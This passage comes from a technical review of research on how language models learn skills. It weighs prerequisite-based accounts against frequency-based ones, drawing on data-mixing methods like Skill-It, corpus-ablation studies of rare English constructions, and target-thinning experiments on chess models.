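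As an example, take a model that is learning Spanish question answering, English question generation and Spanish question generation, with a third of the data for each. Suppose each skill's effect on itself has strength 1, and the first two skills in the table below each have an arrow of strength 0.5 to Spanish question generation. With $\eta = 0.5$, one update looks like this:

| Skill | Loss | Sum in the exponent, before multiplying by $\eta$ | New share | New share without the arrows |
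|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish question answering | 0.4 | 0.4 + 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.4 | 27.0% | 21.9% |
| English question generation | 1.0 | 1.0 + 0.5 × 2.0 = 2.0 | 36.5% | 29.5% |
| Spanish question generation | 2.0 | 2.0 | 36.5% | 48.6% |

The rule multiplies the old share by $e^{0.7} \approx 2.01$ for Spanish question answering and by $e^{1.0} \approx 2.72$ for the other two skills. Dividing by the total makes the shares add up to 100%. Without the arrows, nearly half the data would go to Spanish question generation because its loss is the highest. With them, some of that data goes to the two skills that help the model learn it.

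In practice, Chen and colleagues add up the losses from the last few rounds, usually three, so that old losses stop affecting the mixture.

The rule has a weakness as a model of prerequisites. If the loss on Spanish question answering fell to zero, its sum would still be 1.0, because it has an arrow to another skill with a high loss. But if Spanish question answering helps only as a prerequisite, more practice on it should help little once the model has learned it. The rule can't account for this because the strengths $A_{ij}$ don't change during training.

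### What the mixtures achieved

The logic puzzles come from a test called LEGO. Each puzzle gives each of five letters a value of 0 or 1, either directly or through another letter, and lists the clauses in a jumbled order. For example, the clauses in order might be that $r$ is 1, $y$ is the opposite of $r$, $b$ is the opposite of $y$, $m$ equals $b$, and $q$ equals $m$. The third skill is finding the value of the third letter in the chain, here $b$, which is 1.

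Chen and colleagues used GPT-Neo, a language model with 125 million parameters that had already been trained on general text. The model reached the target loss on the third skill in 35.9% fewer steps when they trained it on equal parts of the first three skills than when they trained it on the third skill alone. Because only a third of the mixture was examples of the third skill, the model needed about a fifth as many of those examples.

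The gains in natural language were smaller. Two experiments compared runs with the same number of steps. In Spanish question generation, a mixture with a quarter of the target data gave a 4.1% lower loss. In stance detection (judging whether a text is for or against something), spending half the training time on text matching (comparing two texts) lowered the loss by 11%. When Skill-It adjusted the mixtures during training, the improvements grew to 5.3% for question generation and 13.6% for stance detection. Most of the benefit therefore came from including the related skills rather than from adjusting their shares.

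The same is true when the aim is to learn all the skills. On LEGO, a model trained on a random sample, in which some skills were five times as common as others, reached an average accuracy of 62.9%, while a model trained with Skill-It reached 99.4%. But a model trained on equal parts of the five skills, without using a graph, reached 98.5%. The Skill-It model did learn faster, and was at least 9.9 points ahead of every alternative halfway through training.

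On 23 task categories from Natural Instructions, average loss with Skill-It was 3.2% lower than with random sampling, but only 0.6% lower than with equal parts of each category, a difference smaller than the reported margins of error. A graph estimated on the small model was somewhat more useful for choosing training data for a 1.3-billion-parameter model, where loss was 1.3% lower than with equal parts.

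The largest test used a model with 3 billion parameters and RedPajama, a collection of web pages, books, code and other text. Chen and colleagues report that Skill-It's mixture scored higher after 1 billion tokens (64.4%) than equal parts of each source did after 3 billion (64.3%). Equal parts had already reached 64.2% after 1 billion tokens, and differences this small could easily be due to chance.

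One LEGO experiment in an appendix tested the order of training more directly. Chen and colleagues ranked the five skills by how badly the model did on each before training, then introduced them gradually, keeping some earlier data in the mixture. Average accuracy was 66.6% when the skills went from easy to hard and 82.8% when they went from hard to easy. Training on equal parts of all five throughout did better than either. The untrained model was probably close to guessing on most of the skills, so the ranking may not have followed the chain, and these results may be weaker evidence than they seem against the idea that a model should learn the early links first.

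### What an arrow shows

If we randomly split a set of Spanish questions into two halves and call each half a skill, training on both halves is the same as training on more of either one. By the definition, there are then arrows in both directions, though neither half is a prerequisite for the other. Chen and colleagues exclude complete graphs from ordered skill sets because any random split produces one. But a graph with only some of the possible arrows can still have arrows between skills that are merely similar.

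Arrows in both directions also appeared between skills that really were different. In one version of LEGO, two letters get their values from the same earlier letter, and neither is needed to work out the other. Training on the two skills together improved both. They share a prerequisite, so practice in either skill is also practice in that prerequisite.

In the addition experiment, an arrow runs from the tens digit to the ones digit, even though the execution dependence runs the other way. With practice on the tens digit, the model learned the ones digit in 32% fewer steps, and so from about a third as many examples of it. This may be because examples of the tens digit also give some practice with the ones column. In 606 + 879, for instance, the tens digit depends on whether 6 and 9 add up to at least 10.

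The estimated graph can also miss real dependencies. In the ordinary LEGO chain, a model needs the third letter to work out the fourth, but adding examples of the third skill made no real difference to learning the fourth. Adding examples of the second skill did help. A puzzle that asks for the fourth letter already gives practice in finding the third, so separate practice may have added little.

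Whether one skill counts as helping another can depend on whether one counts all training steps or only the examples of the target skill. In the version of LEGO with a shared earlier letter, the model took 2,100 steps to learn the fourth skill alone and 2,700 steps to learn it alongside the second, which the fourth uses. By the definition, there is therefore no arrow between them. But only half the examples in those 2,700 steps exercised the fourth skill, so the model learned it from 36% fewer examples of that skill. Chen and colleagues are inconsistent about which to count. They count only examples of the target skill when they describe the LEGO and addition graphs, but all the steps in the captions of the same graphs.

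Testing skills in pairs could also miss some of the strongest dependencies. In the 16-bit parity task, adding just one of the four components to training would still leave a network with 12 bits to find, which would probably take too long. A pairwise graph would then have no arrow from any component to the composite task, even though networks learned that task only when trained with all four.

A single arrow is therefore weak evidence of a prerequisite. At a minimum, we should expect $A$ to help with $B$ more than $B$ helps with $A$. One could measure the help as the share of training saved,

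$$S_{A \to B} = 1 - \frac{N_B(A,B)}{N_B(B)},$$

and check whether $S_{A \to B}$ is larger than $S_{B \to A}$. For a random split, both are zero. For two skills that share a prerequisite, they should be about equal. The pairwise procedure needs no extra runs for this, because researchers can test each mixture on both of its skills. Chen and colleagues don't report the comparison, but in the Alpaca graph at least 94% of the pairs must have arrows in both directions, so the arrows alone say almost nothing about which skill comes first.

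Even if training on one skill helped a second skill more than the reverse, that wouldn't be enough to establish the first as a prerequisite. Training on a large and varied set of examples may help with a narrow skill more than the reverse, whether or not the narrow skill depends on those examples. A real prerequisite may also show little asymmetry, because training on a composite skill gives practice in its components. But if two skills help each other equally, we have no reason from these measurements to call either one the prerequisite.

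### A re-test with sources of text

Two members of the Skill-It team later tested the method again with other researchers. In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of choosing a training mixture with using equal parts. They trained models with 160 million parameters on different combinations of seven sources, such as books, computer code and Wikipedia, and measured perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

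Before the final training run, Skill-It needs a run on each source to estimate its graph. In one test, these runs could each be as long as the final one. In the other, all the preparation together could take at most half as many steps as the final run, which then mixed the sources in the proportions found in the shortened runs. The table shows the perplexity when the sources were mixed in equal parts and how much it changed with Skill-It.

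| Sources | Equal parts | Skill-It, full preparation | Skill-It, short preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers, StackExchange | 16.53 | −0.33 | −0.29 |
| GitHub, C4 | 35.99 | +0.55 | +1.26 |
| Books, StackExchange | 47.19 | −0.73 | −0.53 |
| Scientific papers, books, StackExchange | 35.11 | −0.57 | −0.58 |
| CommonCrawl, GitHub, Wikipedia | 41.58 | −0.20 | +0.49 |
| All seven | 26.43 | −0.18 | +0.31 |

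With full preparation, Skill-It beat equal parts on five of the six combinations, with an average improvement of 0.24. None of the four other existing approaches beat equal parts on more than four. But estimating the graph for all seven sources took seven extra training runs. With short preparation, Skill-It beat equal parts on only three combinations and was 0.11 worse on average.

Chen, Hu and colleagues traced the mixed results of such methods to their estimates of how much training on each source helps with the others. Skill-It assumes that the loss falls in proportion to each source's share of the data, and this assumption fitted the training runs well. But its estimates of how much each source lowers the loss were often inaccurate, because it measures these effects once, before the main run, and then only rescales them as the losses change.

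Aioli also introduces a method of the same name, which repeatedly measures how sources of text affect each other during the main run by training briefly on mixtures dominated by one source at a time. It beat mixing the sources in equal parts on all six combinations, by 0.27 on average, with no extra training runs. So developers can exploit the effects that sources have on each other, but a graph estimated in advance may be a poor guide to them. If some skills are prerequisites for others, we would expect these effects to change during training, since a skill should stop helping once the model has learned it. However, they could also change for other reasons.

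This experiment tested Skill-It's sampling rule. GitHub and Wikipedia each draw on many skills, and an arrow between them would average over all of those. Neither Skill-It's successes nor its failures here show whether skills have prerequisites.

### Graphs written in advance

Some more recent work avoids the work of measuring a graph by starting with a list of skills and relationships that people or language models have written down. In *Skill-Aware Data Selection and Fine-Tuning for Data-Efficient Reasoning Distillation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a tree of mathematical topics in which, for example, Bayes' theorem falls under probability. A language model assigned each of 100,000 solved problems to topics in the tree. The researchers then measured another model's accuracy on each topic and chose 1,000 problems to train it on, giving more weight to topics where its accuracy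 was lower. A topic with 50% accuracy, for example, had 1.6 times the weight of one with 80%.

On five sets of competition problems, this selection raised average accuracy by 0.5 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 0.4 points for an 8-billion-parameter one, compared with 1,000 random problems. Writing the relevant branch of the tree before each solution to the random problems helped more, raising accuracy by 0.8 and 1.3 points. These modest gains don't bear much on prerequisites, because the branches show which topics belong to which larger ones, but not which topics a model has to learn first. If a model is bad at Bayes' theorem, the method adds problems on Bayes' theorem, as the frequency account suggests. Skill-It would also add examples of any other skills with arrows to Bayes' theorem.

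*CurLL* (Kalyan, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a graph of prerequisites. It collects more than 1,300 specific abilities, called indicators, from American guidelines for early childhood and an international primary school curriculum. The indicators cover ages 5 to 10 in five stages. For example, an arrow runs from the indicator for counting up to 20 objects to the one for adding and subtracting numbers of up to three digits. Each arrow has a strength from 1 to 5.

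A language model, Gemma 3, predicted all the arrows. As a check, the researchers counted the arrows between stages and found that most ran from earlier stages to later ones. But the descriptions of the indicators include the stage and the age group, so Gemma may have used these to decide each arrow's direction. A few arrows run backward, including one from an English skill to a science skill from the year before. Another version of the paper attributes the backward arrows to errors in the predictions.

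The researchers also used Gemma to generate 23.4 billion tokens of stories, questions and answers that exercise the indicators, without using the graph. They trained models with 135 million parameters on a single stage, on all the stages mixed together, or on the stages in order. They then used Gemma to grade the models' answers on three kinds of test, for a total score between 3 and 15.

| Training | Score on the earliest stage | Score on the latest stage |
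|---|---|---|
| Earliest stage only | 12.62 | 6.73 |
| Latest stage only | 10.43 | 9.82 |
| All five stages, mixed | 12.73 | 9.79 |
| All five stages, in order | 11.56 | 10.44 |

Training in order gave a better score on the latest stage than mixing the same data, but a worse score on the earliest, so the order of the data matters. But a model would show this pattern if it did best on whatever it had trained on most recently, even if the early stages didn't help with the later ones. The model trained in order also beat the one trained only on the latest stage, which could mean that the earlier stages helped, but it had trained on more than three times as much text. Kalyan and colleagues would need a run with the stages in reverse, or with unrelated text in place of the early stages, to tell these explanations apart.

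The single-stage models also show that asymmetry can mislead about which skills are prerequisites. The model trained only on the latest stage did fairly well on the earliest, while the one trained only on the earliest did poorly on the latest. This is probably because text for older children also exercises the basic skills, and there was about three times as much of it. The asymmetry alone would suggest that the advanced skills are prerequisites for the basic ones.

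Kalyan and colleagues did find one use for the graph. In two comparisons, the skills that declined most when a model moved on to later stages were those with the fewest arrows to other skills. These were physical development, which includes perception and movement, and digital literacy. Perhaps later text gave the model little further practice in them. This result concerns forgetting, so it isn't evidence that a model must learn some skills before others.

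They suggest using their arrows to test whether learning one skill improves another, but they don't report such a test. Their data would suit it well because every example is labeled with the indicator it exercises. One could remove the counting examples, retrain the model, and see whether it takes longer to learn addition.

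## Removing related constructions: how a model learns "a beautiful five days"

Researchers have deleted certain sentences from the training text and trained again to test whether learning one English construction helps a model learn another. In ordinary text, though, how often a word occurs predicts very well when a model learns it, which is strong evidence for the frequency account.

### Word frequency

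Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, trained four language models of different designs and tracked 611 words from a checklist of young children's vocabulary. At about 200 points in training, they measured how well each model predicted each word in sentences it had not trained on. They counted a word as learned by a model once its loss on the word had fallen halfway from random guessing to the lowest loss it ever reached.

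The logarithm of a word's frequency explained 91% to 94% of the variation in when the models learned it. The same measure, taken from the speech children hear, explained 1% of the variation in when children learned a word. The models learned "the" and "was" among their first words and "giraffe" and "popsicle" among their last. Children say "ball" and "dog" early but "if" late, although they hear "if" often.

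Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025) later found a weaker relationship in *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models*. They also measured how well models predict a word where it occurs, and frequency explained 61% of the variation. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because this study used less training data and counted a word as learned when its measurements stabilized. Knowing a word includes knowing where it doesn't belong, so they also measured the probability that models give a word in places where a different one comes next. Frequency explained only 6% of the variation in that measure, though it was still the best single predictor for all nine of their measures.

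The frequency account is likely to hold for single words, because a model can hardly learn to predict "giraffe" from text that never mentions giraffes. But a grammatical construction shares much of its structure with others, so a model might learn it from sentences that don't contain it.

### A rare construction and its corrupted versions

English speakers normally say "five beautiful days", but they can also say "a beautiful five days". The second phrase is odd because "a" goes with a plural noun and the adjective comes before the number. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) studied how models learn this construction from BabyLM, a collection of about 100 million words from sources including conversations, subtitles, children's stories and Wikipedia. They found the construction in 2,448 of its 11.5 million utterances, or about 0.02%.

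They trained small transformers on the original text and on altered versions of it, with three random starts for each version. Whenever they removed sentences, they repeated some of the remaining text to keep the total the same. They then tested the models on 2,027 sentences that people had rated as clearly acceptable, leaving out phrases that occurred in the training text. Each test compared the correct phrase with four corrupted versions.

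| Version | Example |
|---|---|
| Correct | a beautiful five days |
| Adjective and number swapped | a five beautiful days |
| No article | beautiful five days |
| No adjective | a five days |
| No number | a beautiful days |

The score of a phrase $C$ with $|C|$ tokens is

$$\text{score}(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\,\log\frac{p_{\text{model}}(C \mid \text{preceding text})}{p_{\text{unigram}}(C)},$$

where $p_{\text{unigram}}$ depends only on how common each token is in the training text. Dividing by it stops a phrase from scoring well just because its words are common, and dividing by the length makes long and short phrases comparable.

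A model passes a test only if the correct phrase scores higher than all four others. A model that ranked the five phrases at random would pass 20% of the time. Misra and Mahowald instead put chance at $(1/2)^4$, or 6.25%, which treats the four comparisons as independent. They aren't, because they all involve the same correct phrase, so 20% is probably the fairer baseline.

### Learning the construction without seeing it

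Models trained on the original text passed about 70% of the tests. Models trained without any of the 2,448 detected examples passed 47%, well above either estimate of chance. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters and far more training text, passed 83%. Simple statistical models that predict each word from the previous one or three words passed none.

Misra and Mahowald also replaced each example with a scrambled version, such as "five beautiful a days". They tested the resulting models on the scrambled order, again comparing it with four corruptions.

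| Examples in the training text | Phrase tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| a beautiful five days | a beautiful five days | about 70% |
| none | a beautiful five days | 47% |
| five beautiful a days | a beautiful five days | about 43% |
| five beautiful a days | five beautiful a days | 37% |

The models did better on the real construction, which they had never seen, than on a scrambled word order they had seen more than two thousand times. A second scrambled order, "a five beautiful days", gave a similar result. The rest of English presumably contains evidence for the real construction but not for the scrambled ones.

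However, the comparison is somewhat biased against the scrambled orders. Removing the article from "five beautiful a days" leaves "five beautiful days", which is ordinary English. To pass, a model has to score the scrambled phrase above one it has seen many times. The 47% is therefore better evidence than the gap between 47% and 37%.

The 47% could also be too high if the search missed some examples. A final check by hand showed that the search had found 17 of 18 examples, and at that rate it would have left about 140 in the text. To test whether so few could matter, Misra and Mahowald replaced 300 real examples with scrambled ones, and the models hardly got better at the scrambled order. This doesn't quite settle the question, because 300 real examples might teach a model more than 300 scrambled ones.

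### Removing the relatives

Misra and Mahowald then removed other constructions that might have helped. The table shows what happened when the target construction was missing as well.

| Also removed | Example | Utterances | Effect on the score of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pattern with other words in place of "a" | the beautiful five days | 15,781 | almost none |
| "A few", "a dozen" and similar with plural nouns | a few days | 55,373 | large drop |
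| The previous group, plus plural amounts with singular verbs | five miles is a long way | 62,744 | large drop |
| Most adjectives directly after "a" or "an" | a beautiful day | 571,874 | large drop |
| Unrelated text, equal in amount to the largest removal | | 571,874 | small |

Phrases like "the beautiful five days" look the most like "a beautiful five days", but removing them from the training data made almost no difference. Removing both phrases like "a few days", which also put "a" before a plural, and sentences like "five miles is a long way" made the target construction 36.5% less likely on average.

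Misra and Mahowald removed adjectives to test a simpler explanation. In the original text, adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 15 times as often as numbers do, which by itself could lead a model to rate "a beautiful five days" above "a five beautiful days". They removed enough adjectives to make adjectives and numbers equally common in that position. The score also fell in a simple model that uses only the previous three words, so the drop may have little to do with grammar. The other removals barely changed that simple model's score.

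The loss of text can't explain the effect of removing "a few days", because the control removed about ten times as much. But the control sentences were chosen at random, and most probably had nothing to do with days, miles or dollars. Removing "a few days" also gives the model fewer examples of words for amounts. A closer control would have removed sentences that mention days and miles in other constructions.

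These results are also average scores for the correct phrase, whereas the earlier ones were accuracies. A model that has never seen "a few days" may assign a lower probability to the corrupted phrase "a five days" as well as to the correct one, so it might still distinguish the correct phrase from the corrupted ones just as well as before.

Removing the related constructions had a much smaller effect when the target construction stayed in the training text, though the effect was still significant in some cases. The related constructions are therefore at most helpful rather than necessary, since a model with 2,448 examples of the target construction can mostly do without them.

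### What this means for the frequency account

If learning depended only on frequency, a model should not learn a construction that never occurs. When the construction did occur, the number of examples also did not determine how well the models learned it. Misra and Mahowald divided the examples into two halves of 1,224, one with a wide variety of words and one that often repeated phrases such as "a great many things". Models trained on the varied half gave new examples of the construction higher scores than models trained on the repetitive half. Varying only the adjectives or only the nouns also helped, but varying only the numbers did not.

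A defender of the frequency account could define the skill more broadly, as treating an amount as a single thing. "A few days" would then count as practice, and the skill would have more than 60,000 examples instead of none. As with Spanish question generation, the defender would then be accepting that a model can learn one thing by practicing another.

The experiment shows that learning transfers from the common construction to the rare one, but it doesn't show that a model has to learn the common one first. Forming "running" is a component of writing "RUNNING", but nobody has to produce "a few days" to produce "a beautiful five days". More likely, both phrases rely on a shared pattern, like the two LEGO skills that get their values from the same earlier letter.

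The study also measured what the models knew at the end of training, not when they learned it. Finding a delay would require keeping the rare construction in the text, removing related constructions, and testing the model at every checkpoint. Removing related constructions had a small effect on models that did see the rare one, which suggests that any delay had mostly disappeared by the end of training, after up to 20 passes through the text.

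### Word order after "give"

In *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences*, Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach to a much more common choice, the dative alternation. English speakers can say "gave the dog a bone" or "gave a bone to the dog". They tend to put the shorter item first, so "gave it to the boy who signed up for the class" sounds better than "gave the boy who signed up for the class it".

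Yao and colleagues trained small models on about 88 million words of BabyLM and changed only the dative sentences. In the table below, the correlation measures how consistently a model prefers the shorter item first, and the slope measures how much a given difference in length affects that preference. Positive values mean the model prefers the shorter item first.

| Dative sentences in the training text | Correlation | Slope |
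|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.43 | 0.174 |
| Each one in both orders | 0.33 | 0.081 |
| Removed | 0.24 | 0.048 |
| Each one in the opposite order | −0.03 | 0.012 |

The preference survived without any datives, though judging by the slope, only a little over a quarter of it remained. When all the datives were in the opposite order, the preference disappeared but didn't reverse, so something in the other sentences must have counteracted those datives.

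This study dealt more carefully with missed examples. A check of 4,000 utterances that were supposed to contain no datives found one, which suggested that about 2,250 datives remained in the whole text. Yao and colleagues added the same number of datives in the opposite order to cancel them out.

They then looked for the source of the remaining preference by taking text without datives or similar constructions and reordering the parts of every sentence by length. Models trained with short parts first preferred short-first datives. The preference vanished when the order was random, and it reversed in one of two versions with long parts first. Direct examples therefore matter most for datives, but models also apply a tendency they have learned from English as a whole. That tendency isn't a separate skill to teach before the dative, so this is an even less natural case of a prerequisite than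 "a few days".

### Other grammatical patterns

Misra and Mahowald had to guess which constructions might help. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, instead used influence functions, which estimate from gradients how much each training sentence contributed to a model's preferences. They studied 15 grammatical patterns, using pairs of sentences in which only one is grammatical, such as "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" and the same sentence ending in "herself". For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that contain it and removed the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the text.

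For all 15 patterns, accuracy on new pairs fell more after retraining without the sentences that mattered for that pattern than after retraining without random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The median difference was about 12 percentage points. Removing one pattern's sentences lowered accuracy on the other patterns by a median of only 0.3 points, so those sentences weren't just the most useful ones in general. They were also several times as likely as random sentences to share part of the pattern's structure.

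The largest drops mostly came from patterns that the models had never learned well. On one of them, accuracy was 31% even with the full text, below the 50% expected from guessing. In such cases, removing sentences may have shifted a weak preference rather than taken away a skill.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, found that models depended more on direct examples. For each of four patterns, they trained larger models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences containing that pattern. In their two largest training runs, removing these sentences lowered accuracy to about chance or below on three of the four patterns. One of the three involves words like "anymore", which normally need a negative, as in "I'm not playing anymore". Accuracy on 100 pairs testing this pattern fell from 86% to 54%.

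These results are compatible with the ones for "a beautiful five days". Sindlinger and colleagues deliberately chose patterns that seemed to depend on particular examples, and a model can learn only so much about "anymore" from text about other words. On another of the three patterns, the word order of questions, the full model reached only 59%, so removing examples couldn't lower the score much. The researchers also trained each model only once. Still, their results show that a model's ability to learn "a beautiful five days" without examples doesn't extend to grammar in general.

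### Following the effect during training

Few of these studies examine models during training, but *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (2026) does. It concerns errors such as "he disappeared it" for "he made it disappear". According to one theory, children learn to avoid these errors because hearing the correct form teaches them that the other is wrong. The researchers tested models just before and after training steps that contained the correct form, and the losses on the two forms generally rose or fell together. Models trained without the correct form also assigned the error a lower probability, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

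So a related construction can make wrong sentences more likely as well as right ones. This is another reason to want accuracies as well as scores for the models trained without "a few days". The study shows transfer between constructions as it happens, but it doesn't measure whether a model learns either form earlier because of the other.

Marosi and Antal came closer to measuring learning speed, though with computer code instead of grammar. They trained a model without the programming language Rust and then added Rust back. The model reached given levels of accuracy with 13% to 28% of the Rust tokens that an unfiltered model had needed. Other text had evidently prepared it to learn Rust quickly, but removing whole documents makes it hard to say how, because every deleted sentence would also have taught the model other things. Researchers can reduce this problem by leaving the text in place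 and withholding only the targets for one skill.

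## Withholding a skill's training targets in chess, molecules and text

Marosi and Antal left the training text unchanged but dropped some of the predictions from the training signal, a method they call target thinning.

Most of their experiments use small transformers trained on chess games that people played online, with one token per move. The training data contains only lists of moves, so the models have to infer the rules. A player whose king is under attack is in check, and has to move the king, capture the attacker, or block the attack with another piece. The player to move is in check in about 7% of positions.

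Suppose we thin these targets to 10%. The model still reads every game in full, but during training we count its prediction error on only one in ten replies to check. We count errors on all other moves as usual.

The model may still learn something from replies that it sees but isn't trained to predict. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, point out that each token is first a target and then context for the tokens after it. They replaced about a tenth of the tokens in a training text with wrong ones, either only as targets or only as context, and both changes made the model worse at predicting clean text. In chess, a model has to know where the pieces stand after a reply to check to predict the next move, so training on that move may teach it what the reply did. Marosi and Antal therefore also trained models on games without any checks.

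### Comparing models at equal background loss

Marosi and Antal measured how well a model replies to check by comparing the probability it gives to legal replies with the probability it gives to moves that leave the king open to capture. A model's competence is the first probability divided by the sum of the two.

They compared models at equal background loss instead of equal token counts. Background loss is the average prediction error on new games at all positions except the thinned targets. Including those targets would make a model look less advanced just because it is bad at replying to check.

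Earlier results supported using loss to measure progress. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of several sizes on the same text and tested them on 12 tasks. Models with the same loss did about equally well, regardless of their size or how many tokens they were trained on. This may not hold between models with different designs or training text. Marosi and Antal tested the relationship for the skills they studied by fitting a curve from background loss to competence on some of their runs and using it to predict 98 others. The typical error was equivalent to less than one percentage point of competence.

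A chess model with 9.7 million parameters that kept 10% of its check targets reached a competence of 0.70 at a background loss 0.40 nats (natural-log units) lower than a model that kept them all. A loss 0.40 nats lower means that the model gives the right move about 1.5 times as much probability, on a geometric average. So the model with fewer check targets had to get considerably better at the rest of chess before it was equally good at replying to check.

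Removing the same number of targets at random caused no delay, so the delay came from less practice in this skill rather than less training overall. The frequency account predicts this. The delay was similar in much larger models, ranging from 0.29 to 0.49 nats for sizes up to 3 billion parameters.

### How much the rest of the games contribute

Marosi and Antal derived a formula for what the rest of the training data adds. Let $f$ be the share of the skill's targets that the model keeps, and let $O(f)$ be the odds it gives to a legal reply over an unsafe one in a particular position. At equal background loss,

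$$O(f) = f\,O(1) + (1-f)\,O(0).$$

Here $O(1)$ is the value for a model that kept all the targets, and $O(0)$ is the value for a never-supervised model, which kept none. The derivation treats a prediction as a weighted count of the moves that followed similar positions in training. Players in check never leave their king attacked, so a model's tendency to play unsafe moves comes entirely from positions outside check, which thinning doesn't change. The count for legal replies draws on positions both in and outside check, and the part from the skill's own targets grows in proportion to $f$.

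Corpus support, $\tau$, is the contribution of the rest of the data, measured in units of what the skill's full set of targets adds. Marosi and Antal calculate it by comparing the never-supervised model with the fully supervised one:

$$\frac{\tau}{1+\tau} = \frac{O(0)}{O(1)}, \qquad \ln\frac{O(f)}{O(1)} = \ln\frac{f+\tau}{1+\tau}.$$

In chess, $\tau$ was about 0.15 at a background loss of 2.8 nats and about 0.015 at 1.85 nats, when the models were much better. The table shows what this implies.

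| | Support 0.15 | Support 0.015 |
|---|---|---|
| Odds with 10% of targets, relative to full training | 0.25 / 1.15 = 0.217 | 0.115 / 1.015 = 0.113 |
| Change in log odds | −1.53 | −2.18 |
| Odds with no targets, relative to full training | 0.15 / 1.15 = 0.130 | 0.015 / 1.015 = 0.015 |
| Change in log odds | −2.04 | −4.21 |

With no support, a model trained on 10% of the targets would have 10% of the odds that full training gives. Its actual odds are about twice that level early in training and only slightly above it later. If full training gave a legal reply odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% probability, the model trained on 10% of the targets would give it about 66% with the early level of support and 51% with the later level.

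As support fell, the never-supervised model was still learning about check from the rest of the games. Its overall odds rose by half, while the fully supervised model's rose fivefold. A skill's own examples therefore matter more as a model improves, which favors the frequency account.

The formula applies to single positions. When Marosi and Antal combined all positions into one competence figure, the log odds of that figure changed only 55% to 67% as much, because in many positions the model was already nearly certain of a legal or an unsafe move. After allowing for this, the formula was off by about 0.04 in log odds for 15 thinned models, with no parameter fitted to those models.

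They report that a calculation without support, using $\ln f$ alone, was off by 0.92. That comparison seems unfair because it appears to compare the change at a single position with the smaller change in the combined figure. Going by the averages they report, the error would be around 0.3 if both were combined in the same way. This is still several times the full formula's error, so including support does improve the prediction, but by less than the 0.92 suggests. The formula also worked less well for most other skills unless they fitted its parameters, and in the worst case, a bracket-matching task, it was off by 1.7.

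### What a model knows before it practices

The never-supervised model with 64 million parameters learned a lot about which replies to check are good, but it did not learn that it had to get out of check. It gave 48% of its probability to moves that were illegal only because the king was in check, compared with 2% for a fully supervised model. When Marosi and Antal considered only the legal replies, the model's top-ranked move matched the player's in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for the fully supervised model and 30% for a random choice.

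Models trained only on games that contained no checks performed similarly. The legal reply they ranked highest matched the move played in 65% to 68% of games, so the never-supervised models had not learned to choose well by reading other players' replies.

This test overstates the models' ability, though, because the researchers had already removed the illegal moves. The models mostly had to choose a good move, which they can learn to do from ordinary chess. A harder test used pairs of boards with the same two moves available, where the first move answers the check on one board and the second answers it on the other. A model had to prefer the legal move on both boards to get the pair right. Fully supervised models did this in 93% to 97% of pairs. Models trained without checks did it in 65% at the smallest size and 78% at the largest, so they had evidently learned part of what check requires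 from games in which it never happened.

### Returning the missing targets

Marosi and Antal then took chess models that had never been trained on the withheld targets and restored those targets at various checkpoints. They counted how many tokens a model needed before it gave 60% of its probability to legal moves when in check, and divided this by the number that a randomly initialized model of the same size needed. The method goes back to *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021), which expressed the value of earlier training as the amount of extra data a new model would need to do equally well.

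The models needed only 0.10% to 0.78% of the tokens when they started from the most advanced checkpoint of each run. For a model with 9.7 million parameters, roughly 0.79% was about 930,000 tokens, including some 66,000 moves in reply to check.

These figures leave out 50 preparatory training steps. The saved checkpoints contain the model's weights but not the running averages of earlier gradients that the optimizer relies on. Marosi and Antal spent 20 steps rebuilding these averages and another 30 raising the learning rate, without any of the withheld targets. Including those steps raises the figures to between 3.1% and 7.5%. The lower figures measure how many examples of the skill a model needs, and the higher ones measure how much training it takes to add the skill to a saved model.

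The models could also do part of the task already when the targets returned. The 64-million-parameter model gave legal moves 44% of its probability at that point and needed to reach only 60%. In the first eight steps, it moved a third of its probability away from moves that ignored the check, while its ranking of the legal replies stayed the same, so it had mainly learned when to apply an ability it already had.

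Returning the targets early saved much less. Marosi and Antal noted the background loss at which a fully supervised model reaches the 60% level. Models that got their targets back before that point typically learned the skill within 0.04 nats of that loss, despite having missed a long stretch of practice. This is hard to explain if learning depends on the total number of examples, and it suggests that the skill depended on progress in the rest of chess. However, background loss combines everything a model has learned about the other positions, so the result shows that general progress matters, but not that any particular skill had to come first.

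General progress doesn't always make later learning easier. Hernandez and colleagues found that their smallest models, when given plenty of computer code, learned it less well after training on ordinary text than from a random start. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared checkpoints of a language model with 1 billion parameters. After further training to follow instructions, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% worse on several tests than the one from 2.3 trillion, because the longer-trained model lost more of its earlier abilities. These results are compatible with the chess ones, since a model can reach a modest level quickly without ending up at a high one. For comparison, fully supervised chess models of 64 million parameters assigned about 90% of their probability to legal replies.

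### A permuted rule as a control

An advanced model might learn any new rule about chess positions quickly. To test this, Marosi and Antal made up a second rule by consistently replacing each correct move with a different one as the training target. The new targets appeared in the same positions and were just as predictable. Models trained from a random start needed the same amount of data, to within 6%, to learn either rule.

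Starting from the same checkpoints, however, the models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn the permuted rule as to learn the true one. Neither frequency nor complexity explains this, because the two rules had equally many examples and were equally hard to learn from scratch. The models must have learned something from the rest of the games that helped with real replies to check in particular. That fits the definition of a helping prerequisite, although the experiment doesn't identify what it was.

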